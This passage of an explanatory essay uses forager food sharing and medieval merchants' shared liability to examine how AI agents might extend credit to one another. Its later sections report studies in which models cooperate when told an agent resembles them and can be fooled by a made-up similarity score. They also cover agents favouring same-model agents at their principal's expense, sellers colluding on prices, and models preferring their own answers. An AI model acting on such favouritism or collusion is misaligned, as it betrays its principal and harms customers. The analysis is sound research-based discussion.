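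Two agents that work for different principals have no shared interest of this kind, even if they run on the same model. The publisher gains nothing when the software firm makes a profit.

### How much kinship explains

People share food for several reasons at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of kinship. Jaeggi and Gurven's *Natural Cooperators* describes tolerated scrounging, which involves neither kinship nor any expected return. Someone with a large carcass lets others take some because keeping them away would be more trouble than the meat is worth.

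Jaeggi and Gurven compared these explanations in a 2013 meta-analysis of 32 study populations, including human foragers and other primates (abstract reprinted in *Study suggests humans, apes and monkeys all expect something in return*, 2013). After allowing for other explanations, they found a correlation of 0.20 to 0.48 between giving and receiving, depending on how cautiously they measured it. Kinship and tolerated scrounging had effects of similar size.

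Kinship matters, but partners don't have to be related to return favours. The effect of reciprocity was about as strong in other primates as in humans, so it probably doesn't require advanced reasoning. The effect is also modest, since squaring the correlations suggests that reciprocity accounts for roughly 4 to 23 per cent of the variation in sharing.

Some of the apparent effect of kinship may be due to reciprocity. Gurven and Jaeggi (2015), in *Food Sharing*, note that people may choose relatives as partners because they are reliable. Crittenden and Zes (2015), in *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, found that Hadza children in Tanzania may favour kin, but that most pairs who shared food, related or not, shared in both directions.

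Foragers also live with many people who aren't close relatives. *The Relative Importance of “Cooperative Context” and Kinship in Structuring Cooperative Behavior* cites a study of 32 forager societies in which primary kin generally made up less than a tenth of a band. It also cites a study in which people among the Agta of the Philippines and the BaYaka of Congo each had one to four unrelated friends whom they saw as often as close kin.

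The chance of meeting again may partly explain why groups differ. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* compared food sharing in six Agta camps. The three camps with significant reciprocity had more stable membership, with an average stability score of 0.57, compared with 0.28 in the other three. But they were also about twice as large, and six camps are too few to separate the effects of stability and size.

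### Merchants who answered for their townsmen

Medieval merchants extended liability far beyond the family. The economic historian Avner Greif calls their arrangement the community responsibility system, and describes it in *History Lessons* (2006) and at greater length in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*. If a merchant from Pisa failed to repay a loan in Florence, the procedure was roughly this:

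1. The lender complained to the court in Florence.
2. The court checked the complaint and asked Pisa to compensate the lender.
3. If Pisa refused, the court could seize the goods of any Pisan merchant in Florence.
4. Pisa could pay and recover the money from the defaulter, or stop trading with Florence.

In 1238, a woman called Beatrice asked the Florentine court to act against Pisa over a debt that she said a Pisan's heirs owed her. Pisa refused to pay, and the court granted her request.

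The threat could work even against a merchant with no future trade to lose. Suppose an old merchant on his last journey borrows £10. If he keeps the money, refusing to deal with him again would not punish him. But his town has 100 merchants who each earn £1 a year from trade with the lender's town. A year without that trade would cost them £100, so the town is better off repaying the £10 and collecting it from him. The lender needs to know which town the merchant comes from, but nothing about his past conduct.

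Each court favoured its own citizens. Greif argues that this bias led courts to treat foreign lenders fairly, because a court that protected a merchant who cheated put the trade of all its other merchants at risk.

Towns had to prove who their members were and be able to punish them. At the Champagne fairs in France, merchants from each community often had their own lodgings and scribes, and a consul with legal authority over them. A contract written by a community's scribe proved that one of its members had taken on the debt. The charters of Pontefract, Leeds and Great Yarmouth required a defaulter to compensate any neighbour who lost goods because of him. If he didn't, the town could take his property and expel him.

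Greif has good evidence that the system was widespread. By 1256, towns with 65 per cent of England's urban population had charters that provided for such seizures. Of 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties from before 1300, 33 mention the system. But historians can't follow individual merchants over time in the records, so they can't tell how much of the trade was between complete strangers.

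### Why the system declined

As towns and trade grew, townspeople no longer all knew one another, and outsiders could more easily pass as members. In 1275, a court at the St Ives fair in England tried to hold merchants from Leicester liable for the debt of Thomas Coventry. The merchants said he had never belonged to their community. Coventry then turned up, said he was from Leicester, and sued his accusers for damages. They replied that the court had no power over them because they came from London, which was exempt.

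The system also divided towns. Wealthy merchants gained little from it because they could borrow on their own reputations, and they risked a lot because they had valuable goods abroad that a foreign court might seize. London's merchants had won their exemption in the 1130s but kept the right to seize other people's goods. In 1279, Florence, Venice, Genoa and many other Italian cities agreed to abolish the system.

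England abolished shared liability for debts in 1275, before it had a good replacement. According to a statute of 1283, merchants were losing money because the law gave them no quick way to recover what they had lent. The French crown put royal officials in charge of justice at the Champagne fairs, but decided in 1326 that this had reduced trade and restored the old system there.

### The principal as guarantor

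An AI agent's principal could take the place of the town. The principal can keep its agents' records, limit what they do and replace any that cheat, and it usually outlasts them.

The law already supports part of this arrangement. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an order that an agent places within its scope binds whoever deployed it. Both the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and India's Information Technology Act recognise contracts made electronically. An agent can't owe a legal duty, so an IOU that binds no principal probably has no legal debtor.

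The limits of an agent's authority are harder to settle. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a user who asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking opportunities at Davos, and the agent agrees to pay a five-figure sum to sponsor an event. The paper argues that a request this general shouldn't authorise a commitment this large. If the agent had no spending cap and didn't have to ask for confirmation, its developer or deployer might be liable instead of the user. A creditor should therefore check the borrowing limit in an agent's signed credential before accepting a promise from it.

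Some agents may have nobody to answer for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls these orphan agents, such as those whose deployer has died, dissolved or hidden its identity. It proposes requiring agents to be registered to a responsible person or organisation before they do any significant business. It also describes a perverse incentive. If a principal's liability depends on how closely it controls its agent, the principal can reduce its liability by exercising less control.

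Other parties could share the liability. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that an agent's provider should answer for actions outside the agent's permissions, and the account holder for fraudulent or malicious instructions. High-risk providers might have to buy insurance or post a bond. Landlords in medieval Bruges were similarly liable for the contracts of the foreign merchants who rented their houses. A company that hosts AI agents could give a similar guarantee and charge for it.

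For small debts, the guarantee has to work without a court, because nobody will sue over 40 cents. Suppose the software firm runs 20 agents, and each earns it 5 cents a week from dealing with the publisher. If one of them defaults on 40 cents, the publisher can stop dealing with all 20. That would cost the firm $1 a week, so it would lose more than the 40 cents within the first week. If the publisher could cut off only the defaulter, the firm would take eight weeks to lose 40 cents.

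This advantage disappears if all 20 agents default together. The firm then gains $8 and again takes eight weeks to lose as much. In a note to his model, Greif likewise gives a stricter condition for when all of a town's borrowers cheat at once. The publisher should therefore limit the firm's total debt as well as each agent's.

Small principals could also guarantee one another's debts, as townsmen did. They would need a reliable list of members and a way to make a defaulter pay. Large companies would have good reason to stay out, as London did, because they can already get credit in their own names and have more for creditors to seize.

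### Agents that know they are alike

Many AI agents run on the same few models, so they resemble one another as relatives do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents cooperate more when told how similar they are.

Nine models played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as CoopEval. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, and 0 if only that player cooperated. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and gave a score, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. Each model made ten decisions at each step.

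Suppose a player treats the score s as the chance that the other player will make the same choice, and otherwise expects the other player to defect. Cooperating is worth 2s points on average and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating pays when s is above 50 per cent. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2, so the threshold is c/b, as in Hamilton's rule.

The reasoning is different, though, because a player that follows it takes its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, rather than valuing the other's points. Evidential decision theory accepts this reasoning, but causal decision theory rejects it because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

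Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated once the score reached a threshold between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout.

Cooperation depended much less on where the score came from. When Kundu and colleagues said that it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, recognised it as noise. Even these two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. A cheat could exploit this by making up a high score.

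Models also tended to overestimate how similar they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, their answers differed so much that scores based on agreement led to almost no cooperation. When the models read one another's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and achieved 62 per cent of the possible gain from cooperating. With scores based on agreement in tests of moral reasoning or personality, they achieved about 72 per cent.

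Similarity would probably help less with credit than it did in this game, where both players chose at the same time. With credit, the publisher's agent delivers the translation before the software firm's agent decides whether to repay. The debtor can no longer treat its own choice as evidence of whether it will get the translation, so similarity gives it no new reason to repay.

Other evidence that models favour their own kind is weaker. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models gave in to a majority of their peers 13.3 per cent of the time when the peers had no group identity, 16.7 per cent on average when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 16.4 per cent when they came from the same model family. That last increase over the first rate was small enough to be due to chance. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which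 models judging answers preferred their own. This preference could distort reputations if agents rate the work of agents running on the same model.

### Favouritism, collusion and shared failures

An agent that favours similar agents could harm its own principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human agent's duty of loyalty requires that all the benefits of the agent's actions go to the principal. Its example is a shopping agent that might pass over a lower price because it has hidden instructions to prefer certain sellers. An agent that gave easier credit to agents running on the same model, without evidence that they repay more often, would risk its principal's money for no return.

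Cooperation between agents can also harm outsiders. In Kundu and colleagues' version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two competing sellers set prices between $2 and $5, and the cooperative outcome is for both to charge $5. Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as it had in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which benefits the sellers at their customers' expense.

Merchant guilds raise the same concern. In *Social Capital and Collusion*, Dessí and Ogilvie model guilds as colluding with rulers and question some historians' view that guilds' close ties made trade safer for everyone. Greif accepts that guilds such as the Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns, began by protecting merchants' property but later used their power to prevent competition.

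Similar agents are poor insurers for one another, like osotua partners hit by the same drought. Gurven and Jaeggi give the example of six foragers who each find nothing on 60 per cent of days. If their luck is independent and they pool their food, all six go without on only 0.6⁶, or 4.7 per cent, of days. If six copies of an agent failed at the same rate but always together, they would have nothing to share 60 per cent of the time.

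Shared liability has a similar weakness. A town could cover one merchant's default because the others were still trading. If a faulty update stops all 20 of the software firm's agents, they may owe the publisher $8 worth of code checks that none of them can do. The firm would then have to pay in money or hire someone else to do them. Before relying on a principal's guarantee, a creditor should find out whether the principal could still pay if all its agents stopped working.
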